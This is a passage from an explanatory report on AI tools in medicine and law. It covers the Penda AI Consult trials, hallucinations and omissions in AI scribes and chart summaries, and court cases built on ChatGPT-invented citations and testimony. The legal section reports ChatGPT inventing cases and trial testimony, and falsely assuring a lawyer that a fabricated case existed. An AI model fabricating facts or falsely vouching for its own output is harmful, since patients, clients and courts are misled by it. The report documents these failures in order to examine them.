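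The physicians saw only the written record. Suppose a clinical officer asks whether there is blood in a child's stool, hears that there isn't, and doesn't write it down. A physician may rate this as a history-taking error. If AI Consult prompts the officer to type the answer, the physician no longer sees an error, but the child gets the same care. The record can also look complete when the officer has missed an important symptom. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) makes this objection to the Penda study, pointing out that a later review of records mostly tests whether they are internally consistent.

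Some of the results fit this explanation. History-taking improved most, with 32% fewer errors, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end). Korom and colleagues found a 13% reduction in treatment errors when physicians rated the notes, but 22% when GPT-4.1 rated them and 19% when o3 did. They acknowledge that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and other OpenAI models then graded those notes.

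Documentation probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the groups, though. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed wrong medicines less often, and removing metronidazole from a child's prescription changes the treatment as well as the record. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (agreement was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance). Such disagreement usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one.

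### A trial that followed the patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients do better when clinicians use AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that all of an officer's patients were in the same group. If patients had been randomised individually, officers could have applied what they learned from the alerts to patients in the comparison group.

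The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians from an independent Kenyan panel judged each reported event. The assistants reached nearly everyone, a much higher share than in the earlier study.

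Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in designing, analysing or reporting the trial.

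### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, yet the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. Calculated directly from the counts, the odds ratio is:

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

The adjustment accounts for each patient's clinic and officer. This matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw officers with AI and 401 saw officers without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where most patients saw officers with AI, the tool will look worse in the raw totals than it is.

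An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Patients treated with AI do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them go to the clinic with sicker patients. A few officers who happened to have many patients and many failures could also distort the raw totals. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect, although it depends on a statistical model and is based on only 196 failures.

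NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the reduction in adjusted odds. Slightly more patients had treatment failures in the AI group than in the comparison group, though a reader could easily take the figure to mean that fewer did.

The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large short-term benefit is therefore unlikely in these clinics, but the results are consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or a very small harm.

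The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Detecting half that difference takes roughly four times as many patients, so detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5% would take around 40,000. Deaths and hospitalisations are rarer, so detecting a modest change in those would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

### Notes, prescriptions and red alerts

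The expert panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the completeness of the note and the treatment plan. This result, from a Kenyan panel and a more independent research team, supports the earlier one, but the panel still judged only the written record.

Prescribing did not clearly change. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without it. The panel's judgements of whether antibiotic use was correct also did not differ clearly between the groups. This comparison included only 315 patients, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. The trial also found no clear difference in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or started treating it.

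Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI, more than the four cents the model cost to run. The four cents doesn't include the cost of building or maintaining the tool. Officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, or the larger sample may have revealed a small drop in prescribing. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The panel also checked 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' decisions justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was sound and officers seldom followed it fully, they probably failed to use good advice in most of the unjustified decisions, as did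 many physicians in the NOHARM study.

A review of red alerts can't reveal dangerous plans that the tool marked with a green tick. Korom and colleagues describe three safety reports in which the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one about a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. They also describe an infant with low oxygen levels who died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. Red alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts for this infant.

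### The earlier review that found harmful advice

A more worrying result from the same clinics is that the tool gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 59% of those. Sivanathan and colleagues, who cite this result in arguing against letting LLMs assess patients without a clinician, say the tool's high average performance hid this harm.

The figures come from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which many of the trial's researchers co-wrote. Physicians reviewed 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024 and found harmful advice in 115. They considered it a major safety concern in 37 and a minor one in 78. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, a total of 67 of 115, or 58%. The 59% figure seems to come from adding two rounded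 percentages.

This review and the trial covered different versions of the tool. In 2024 clinicians still had to press the button, and the reviewers looked only at the option that returned several paragraphs of general advice. They judged each response as a whole, whereas the trial's panel judged red alerts about specific problems. The drop from 7.8% to 4.2% is therefore not evidence that the tool became safer. The review also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients would have been better off without the tool. The reviewers had safety concerns about the clinicians' own notes, written before they pressed the button, in 37% of encounters. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

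The model misread some local shorthand, taking "FGC" ("fair general condition") to mean "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This could be automation bias, but a simpler possibility is that busy clinicians mostly left their plans alone. When the researchers re-examined the cases marked as major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "adopts" such advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually requires changing the plan. Many of the major cases were also judgement calls, and a single reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37.

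Even so, endorsing a mistake is a failure for a tool meant to catch mistakes, because the clinician may stop looking. Tests with planted errors give a better estimate of how often wrong advice changes a correct decision.

### A small benefit or better paperwork

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, calls its results "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. On this reading, AI Consult is safe and improves decisions, but any benefit to patients was too small for the trial to detect. Alastair Denniston, another researcher on the trial, points out that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up without much treatment. The 2025 study fits this view, since about 96% of the patients Penda reached said they felt better, even though physicians found treatment errors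 in about half or more of visits.

The opposite reading is that the tool mostly improves documentation. Its clearest gains are in ratings of the notes, which are the outcomes most easily influenced by a tool that reads notes and prompts changes. Specific actions, such as prescribing the right antibiotic or starting treatment for high blood pressure, did not clearly improve. Better notes have some value, especially to the next clinician who sees the patient, but most clinics would adopt the tool for other reasons.

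A small benefit seems more likely than none, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. Clinicians removed unsuitable drugs in response to alerts, and the adjusted estimate favours the tool. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, so a clinic with lower standards might gain more, if it had the staff to coach clinicians and the medicines to act on the advice.

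The trial also does not support calling the tool "safe". The researchers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to it, but the confidence interval for the odds of death or hospitalisation runs from 70% lower with AI to 94% higher, so the trial could have missed a serious harm.

A 14-day follow-up would miss some benefits too. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, which she took for a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she says, she would have sent him home. His cold might have cleared up within two weeks, in which case his parents would not have reported a failure when phoned.

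Researchers could test the two readings more directly by measuring care without relying on the record. They could send actors, all trained to present the same illness, to officers with and without the tool, and note what the officers ask, examine and prescribe. This would take far fewer visits than a trial of treatment failure. It would show whether the tool changes care, but not whether the change makes patients healthier.

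## AI-written clinical notes and chart summaries

AI Consult comments on notes that a clinician has typed. Other tools write part of the record. An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note from it. A chart summariser condenses a patient's existing notes for whoever sees the patient next.

Mistakes by these tools can last much longer than bad advice from a chatbot, which has no further effect once a doctor rejects it. When a clinician signs a note containing a wrong statement, later clinicians rely on the statement as fact, and later AI tools use it as source material.

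### From a conversation to a note

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how Stanford's emergency department uses DAX Copilot, an AI scribe from Microsoft. The doctor records the visit with a phone app. Within minutes of the end of the recording, the software fills in four sections of the note: history of the illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. The doctor reviews the draft, and the note includes a statement that the doctor did so and that the patient knew about the tool.

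Speech recognition software first turns the recording into a transcript, and an LLM then rewrites the transcript as a note. Either step can go wrong. The speech software may mistake hydroxyzine, a drug for itching, for hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure. The LLM may introduce other errors:

- Invention: the note describes normal heart sounds, although the doctor never listened to the heart.
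- Omission: the patient mentions chest pain on the stairs, and the note leaves it out.
- Wrong attribution: the patient's husband says he takes warfarin, and the note lists it among her medicines.

The physical examination section of a note is especially prone to error because doctors often examine patients in silence. Unless they say their findings aloud, the recording doesn't contain them, and an LLM that fills the gap is likely to write that they were normal.

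*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) measured errors in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries, omissions of relevant information in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. A third had no errors. Most errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, but three had the potential to cause permanent harm or worse.

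Newer models seem to make things up less often. MedAgentBrief, a tool built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafts summaries of hospital stays overnight. In a 10-week pilot described by epocrates, the rates were 2% for made-up content, 25% for missing facts and 20% for mistakes. Many of the missing facts were events that happened after the software wrote its draft. These figures come from the doctors who used the drafts, and junior clinicians in a simulation missed most of GPT-4o's hallucinations, so the true rate of made-up content may well be higher.

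### How much of the chart a summariser uses

Epic, a major supplier of hospital record systems, builds summarisers into its software. According to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the one for outpatient clinics automatically selects a patient's recent notes unless the clinician picks others, and it can process at most 24,000 characters (about 4,000 words) or 30 notes. A patient with a long illness will therefore have many notes that the tool never processes. At the time of the trial, the system did not store the summaries in the chart, which limits how far an error can spread, although a clinician can still repeat it in the next note.

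Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's hospital version, IP Insights, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their preprint. The tool had generated 706 summaries for 445 encounters, using an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

The researchers built an AI detector to count hallucinations. It splits each summary into "atomic content units", or single claims. For example, "has taken metformin for diabetes since 2019" contains a drug, a reason and a date, each of which can be right or wrong. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and compared its results with physicians' judgments on five more. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in the remaining 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 claims in a typical summary.

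The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units, so they differed on about nine. If the same error rate applied to the other summaries, the true hallucination rate could be between about 9% (if every disagreement were a false alarm) and about 15% (if every one were a missed hallucination). Five summaries are also too few to show whether the detector works equally well on all kinds of patients.

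Measured hallucination rates also depend on what counts as a hallucination. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), an automated judge checked notes from 100 conversations between physicians and patients. It flagged 35.2% of the content when it accepted only what someone had literally said, and 9.1% when it allowed reasonable clinical inferences. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. The IP Insights study would count a slightly wrong date and an invented heart attack as one unit each, so Yesil Science is probably overstating when it calls the study's flagged claims "fabricated".

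Yesil Science also describes the tool's use of 5.8% of the notes as cherry-picking, which also seems a little harsh. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a small share of them can contain a much larger share of the important facts. The risk of missing a fact is greatest when one clinician wrote it down years ago and nobody has repeated it since.

When clinicians regenerated an AI summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. New notes may explain some of the differences, but two doctors could still read different histories of the same patient.

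Almost all the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, 46.1% used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. Nearly half (45.9%) were comfortable relying on it with little verification. Given the hallucination rate, that is more worrying than the distrust Yesil Science infers from the same figure.

Clinicians may miss omissions even when they check an AI summary against its source. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the source documents to highlight important sentences that were missing. They found only about half of the omissions.

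### How a missing allergy reaches a prescription

Wael Salloum, a cofounder of the clinical AI company Mendel, told MDedge about summaries that listed "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies. Suppose a woman sees her family doctor about knee pain and mentions that amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, once made her face swell. A doctor described the reaction in a note years ago but never added it to her allergy list. The table shows how the error passes from this visit to a prescription by another doctor.

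| Stage | What happens | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The scribe's draft says "no known drug allergies". | The doctor remembers the conversation, corrects the draft and updates the allergy list. |
| Signing | The doctor signs the note between patients. | The patient reads the note online and reports the mistake. |
| Summary | Months later, she sees another doctor about a tooth infection. A summariser repeats the statement from the recent note and never processes the old one. | The new doctor searches the older notes or asks her about allergies. |
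| Prescribing | The doctor orders amoxicillin. The software checks the allergy list, finds nothing and gives no warning. | The doctor rings the family doctor, who remembers the reaction. |
| Dispensing | The pharmacy prepares the drug. | The pharmacist asks about allergies or has an older record of the reaction. |
| First dose | She opens the packet at home. | She recognises the name. |

Checking the prescription against the recent note or the allergy list would not reveal the problem, because both are wrong. Someone has to ask the patient or find a source independent of the new note. If she arrives at the hospital unconscious, staff can only look for an independent source.

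Another AI tool is unlikely to catch an error in an AI-written note. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that researchers at Mount Sinai found that models tend to accept false medical statements written in confident clinical language. Slides from the National Academies use the term "laundered history" for an AI scribe's error that passes from the note to the patient's problem list and a disease registry, and that the next AI summary then treats as confirmed.

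Wrong attribution can cause the opposite problem. If a patient's husband is allergic to penicillin and the note records the allergy as hers, doctors may avoid the best antibiotic for her infections for years. The error causes no obvious harm, so nobody has much reason to check the record.

### Trials of ambient scribes

The first randomised trials of ambient scribes appeared in late 2025. They mainly measured clinicians' time and wellbeing, and did not track whether errors in the notes carried over into later care.

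In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and other researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX it fell by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect in those visits may have been larger.

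Work exhaustion scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, improved by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. Physicians said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both tools, and reported one mild adverse event.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) tested a scribe made by Abridge. All 66 clinicians eventually got the tool, starting at randomly assigned times. With it, they spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, and their combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers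 removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

In a third trial, 160 clinicians each tried two scribes (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing ambient scribes*). One saved about three minutes a day more than the other, and burnout fell with both. Because no group worked without a scribe, the trial can't show how much of that fall the tools caused.

The reduction in burnout seems more consistent than the time saved. A multi-site study found only modest time savings. Its senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that these savings probably can't fully explain the change in burnout. Doctors may find it less tiring to listen without typing. However, participants in these trials knew whether they had a scribe and reported their own burnout, so enthusiasm for a new tool could account for part of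 the improvement.

A UCLA trial of Epic's outpatient summariser gives some reason to suspect this. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that Chin, Zhu and colleagues gave the tool to about half of 284 clinicians for 90 days. Those clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of its summaries and saved 1.2 seconds per encounter, yet their reported task load fell by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale. In the UCLA scribe trial, it fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla. A tool that clinicians mostly ignored seems unlikely to have lightened their work nearly as much as a scribe. More than half of those clinicians also raised concerns about inaccurate information or other limitations.

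The trials provide less evidence about accuracy. In the Abridge trial, another LLM graded 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. These averages don't compare AI-written notes with human ones, although Consultant360 concludes that the scribe saved time "without loss of note quality". The trial did compare the two on billing codes. Professional coders gave notes written with the scribe 6.87 out of 10 for how well the diagnosis codes matched the documentation, and human-written notes 5.94. The better match benefits the clinic, but a code can match a note perfectly even if the note misreports the visit.

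Time saved on notes could improve care if clinicians spend it with patients. Twenty patients interviewed during the Abridge trial described their clinicians as more attentive and the notes as easier to read. In the multi-site study, clinicians with scribes saw half a patient more per week on average, which is useful where people wait months for an appointment. But UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says longer studies are still needed to measure the effect on the quality of care.

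### Comparison with human notes

Human-written records are full of errors too. Doctors write many notes from memory at the end of a long day. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* quotes a description of existing records as having "lengthy cut-and-pasted content", so wrong statements were spreading from note to note well before AI arrived. AI summaries also only need to be as good as what a busy doctor can find in a few minutes.

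The most direct comparison is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which covered 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Reviewers who did not know who had written each summary rated the LLM's and the doctors' about equally and had no overall preference. The LLM's summaries contained more errors, an average of 2.91 compared with 1.82, according to *CuraView* (2026). The extra errors were mostly omissions and inaccuracies, and hallucinations were equally common in both sets.

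That last result may make doctors look worse than they are. The researchers point out, in a passage quoted by Healthcare Innovation, that a doctor may include facts she knows that aren't in the notes. A reviewer who has only the notes would count these as hallucinations even if they are true. An LLM working from the same notes lacks that knowledge, so its unsupported statements are more likely to be false.

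In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts found 286 unsupported statements in 100 doctor-written summaries and 114 in 100 AI-written ones. This comparison has the same problem, because the experts checked the doctors' summaries against one section of the hospital record, not everything the doctors knew.

A pilot covering 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York also looked at how doctors edited the drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that trainee doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. The senior doctors who reviewed them afterwards found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries. The trainees may have edited less because the text was polished, in which case some of the time saved came from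 checking less.

NYU Langone now links each fact in a summary to the note it came from. This should make invented facts and wrong attributions easier to catch, because a reader can check the source. The links help much less with omissions, because no link leads the reader to an allergy that the summary left out.

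## Invented cases and testimony in court filings

Lawyers who file AI-written falsehoods often get caught because opponents and judges review their work, whereas an error in a medical record can go unnoticed for years. Judges have described hundreds of these incidents in their rulings, sometimes in great detail. The rulings also show that opponents miss invented cases more often than one might expect.

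### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year period.

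In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, Judge Castel set out the prompts that the lawyer Steven Schwartz gave ChatGPT while researching the case. Schwartz had only practised in state courts. His firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and he never asked whether that argument was right. ChatGPT produced the argument without citing any cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up.

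Schwartz looked for the full decision in one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he looked before first citing the case or only before sending the court an excerpt, but either way he said nothing. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked it for flow and grammar but read none of the cases.

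They filed it on March 1, 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but says he assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to get. In April the judge, who had also searched for the cases, ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions. LoDuca got an extra week by falsely saying he was on vacation. The lawyers then submitted copies or excerpts of eight decisions, six of them written by ChatGPT.

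Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The decision starts with one passenger's death and then moves to a different passenger who was denied boarding. Another invented decision cites itself as precedent.

Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. This answer did not verify the case, because an LLM answers questions about its earlier output the same way it produced that output, by predicting likely text. Schwartz first presented the exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him. He later said that he had asked the question only in May, when he already suspected that the case was invented, and Castel counted the changing story against him.

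The lawyers admitted on May 25 that the cases were invented. Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT named as the author of an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April.

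### What the count of cases includes

Such filings were still rare in October 2023, when a federal judge in New Mexico found invented opinions in another case. He wrote that it appeared to be only the second such case in any federal court, according to Government Technology. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of such cases worldwide. A version with entries up to mid-December 2025 listed 979 cases, and the total has grown since. In that version, 50 entries are dated December 3 to 15, about four a day.

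Of those 50 entries, 31 concern people without a lawyer, 18 concern lawyers and one concerns a judge. Fining lawyers will therefore do little about a large part of the problem. The sample covers only two weeks, so it can't establish the split for the whole database.

Charlotin includes a ruling only if the court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. With some exceptions, an opponent's accusation is not enough. In about two-thirds of the December entries, the use of AI is implied rather than established. He doesn't try to track every false citation, since people can invent or garble cases without AI.

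The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI and checked properly. A thousand bad filings would be 10% of ten thousand AI-assisted filings but only 0.01% of ten million. The count also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, ones that lawyers withdrew before a judge commented, and rulings that Charlotin hasn't found. It can also include one dispute more than once. For example, *Russell v. Mells*, a Florida appeal, appears twice in the December sample.

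### Four kinds of false material

Lawyers and judges often call all of these "fake citations", but some are much harder to find than others. Judge Bush's opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) gives many examples. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, not counting possible typing errors.

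The judges also asked the two lawyers whether they had used AI. The lawyers refused to answer and said that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court did not expressly find that AI was responsible. The errors still illustrate what a checker has to look for. Three of the table's examples come from *Whiting*, and the fourth comes from a murder appeal in New Mexico.

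| Kind of falsehood | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A 2024 ruling called *Berg v. Knox County*, on when a judge must step aside | Look up the citation |
| False quotation | Three phrases that do not appear in *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court decision | Open the case and search for the words |
| Real case misdescribed | A bankruptcy decision about notice to a creditor, cited in a complaint about deadlines and electronic filing | Read the case |
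| Invented fact | Trial testimony from a police officer who does not exist | Search the trial record |

Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, but a careless search can miss an invented case. Whiting's lawyers cited a 2022 decision, *Jones v. Hamilton County*. The Sixth Circuit decided a case with that name, but in 2023 and under a different citation. The lawyers also cited *Jones* as holding that people without a lawyer are exempt from a certain kind of sanction, when the court had upheld one. Someone who searched only for the name would have found a real case and might have checked no further.

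Misdescribed cases are harder to identify than invented ones, because lawyers have long stretched precedents in their clients' favour, and people can disagree about whether a real case supports an argument.

Of the 50 December entries in Charlotin's database, 41 include an invented authority, 23 a false quotation and 22 misdescribed material, with many entries in more than one group. Invented cases may be the most common problem, but the counts are probably affected by how easy each kind of error is to prove. As more lawyers use tools that search real legal databases, invented cases should become rarer, and errors that are harder to prove will probably make up a larger share.

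### A murder appeal with invented witnesses

Oscar Renee Sandoval is appealing his conviction for murdering the mother of his children. His lawyer, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". ChatGPT invented police testimony, and Aarons said he had not understood how far AI could hallucinate facts (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*).

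The resulting brief contained testimony from four people who did not exist, two of them police officers. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which summarises the court's order, the brief also attributed false testimony to Danny Stanton about threats from the defendant, and to Linda Stanton about threats her husband had received. It gave false accounts of the shooter's clothes and misrepresented two of the court's decisions. The false testimony about threats could have hurt Sandoval, the defendant the brief was meant to help.

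No legal database would have revealed these inventions, because they concerned what happened at one trial. Only someone with the transcript could find them, and murder trial transcripts are long. Aarons admitted that he had verified neither the facts nor the law before signing.

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt and ordered him to pay $5,000 to a fund that protects clients. The justices also referred him to the disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before them until the board finishes any proceedings. They struck all the briefs in the appeal, so a public defender has to start again. Sandoval's appeal has been delayed but not lost. Aarons had not told Sandoval about the false material or the contempt proceedings, and the justices found that Aarons lacked remorse and concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made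 an honest mistake.

### Why the lawyers' own checks failed

Some of these lawyers were short of time. In March 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals fined William Ghiorso $10,000 over a brief with 15 hallucinated cases. According to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*, he had serious health problems and had already asked for numerous extensions. The fine could have been $16,500. A deadline explains why a lawyer might use AI, but it doesn't explain as well why he wouldn't look up 15 citations, which takes less time than writing a brief.

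Often one person did the research and another signed the filing. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, although he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court. In a later federal case in New Mexico, a freelance lawyer hired through a service called LAWCLERK did the research. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that the judge fined the lawyer who filed the brief $1,500 and told him to report himself and the freelancer to the bar authorities. A lawyer who signs a filing based on someone else's research may not know that AI was involved. He can still look up the cases, so his duty to check them doesn't depend on knowing how a colleague found them.

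English lawyers have made the same mistakes. In June 2025 the High Court in London decided *Ayinde v Haringey* together with a second case. Ayinde was a homeless man with a claim against a London council, and his barrister had filed a document citing five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to write it, but the judges did not accept her explanation. They found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose to refer her to her regulator instead.

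In the second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The judges wrote that guidance alone was not enough to stop the misuse of AI, and called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

In *Whiting*, Bush quotes other courts' observation that AI tends to hallucinate when few or no real authorities support what the lawyer wants. Schwartz's prompts fit that description well. A lawyer who turns to ChatGPT after finding no support for an argument in a database is therefore using it where it is least reliable, and is probably most eager to believe the answer.

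### Opponents who did not check

Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases in two weeks. Judges have begun to criticise lawyers who fail to check their opponents' citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court imposed a $10,000 sanction in September 2025 on a lawyer who had cited fabricated cases. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that the court also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers seemed not to have noticed the fabrications until the court raised them.

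Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. The judge said lawyers must do at least a basic check, but imposed no sanction because the lawyer had not cited any invented cases himself. The federal court for northern Mississippi and the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, have also faulted lawyers for missing their opponents' false citations.

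In a California dispute over a dog, a judge adopted an order that cited two invented cases. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted to share custody of the dog with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. Her lawyer cited the cases in a letter. His lawyer replied without noticing that they were invented, then cited both in the proposed order she drafted for the judge.

Torres Campos later argued on appeal that the trial judge had relied on invented law. Munoz's lawyer insisted that the cases were real and supplied more details about them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the lawyer wrote that Torres Campos's inability to find them "underscores the incompetence that led to his appeal's dismissal". In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the cases were fake and the judge had been wrong to rely on them. But it let the ruling against Torres Campos stand, holding that he had lost the right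 to complain because his own lawyer had put the cases in the proposed order.

Opposing lawyers normally catch each other's mistakes, but this check is weakest when both sides use AI carelessly. A lawyer who lets AI write the reply may never open the cases the other side cited, which leaves the judge and court staff to find the mistakes. Amir (2026), in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides were using AI to argue it.

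Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate for missing errors in an opponent's. He has a point, because checking takes time and an honest client may have to pay for it. But lawyers already have to read the main cases the other side cites to answer them. Refusing to award these lawyers fees, as in *Noland*, seems a reasonable middle course because it gives them a reason to check without treating a missed error as misconduct.

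### What clients lost

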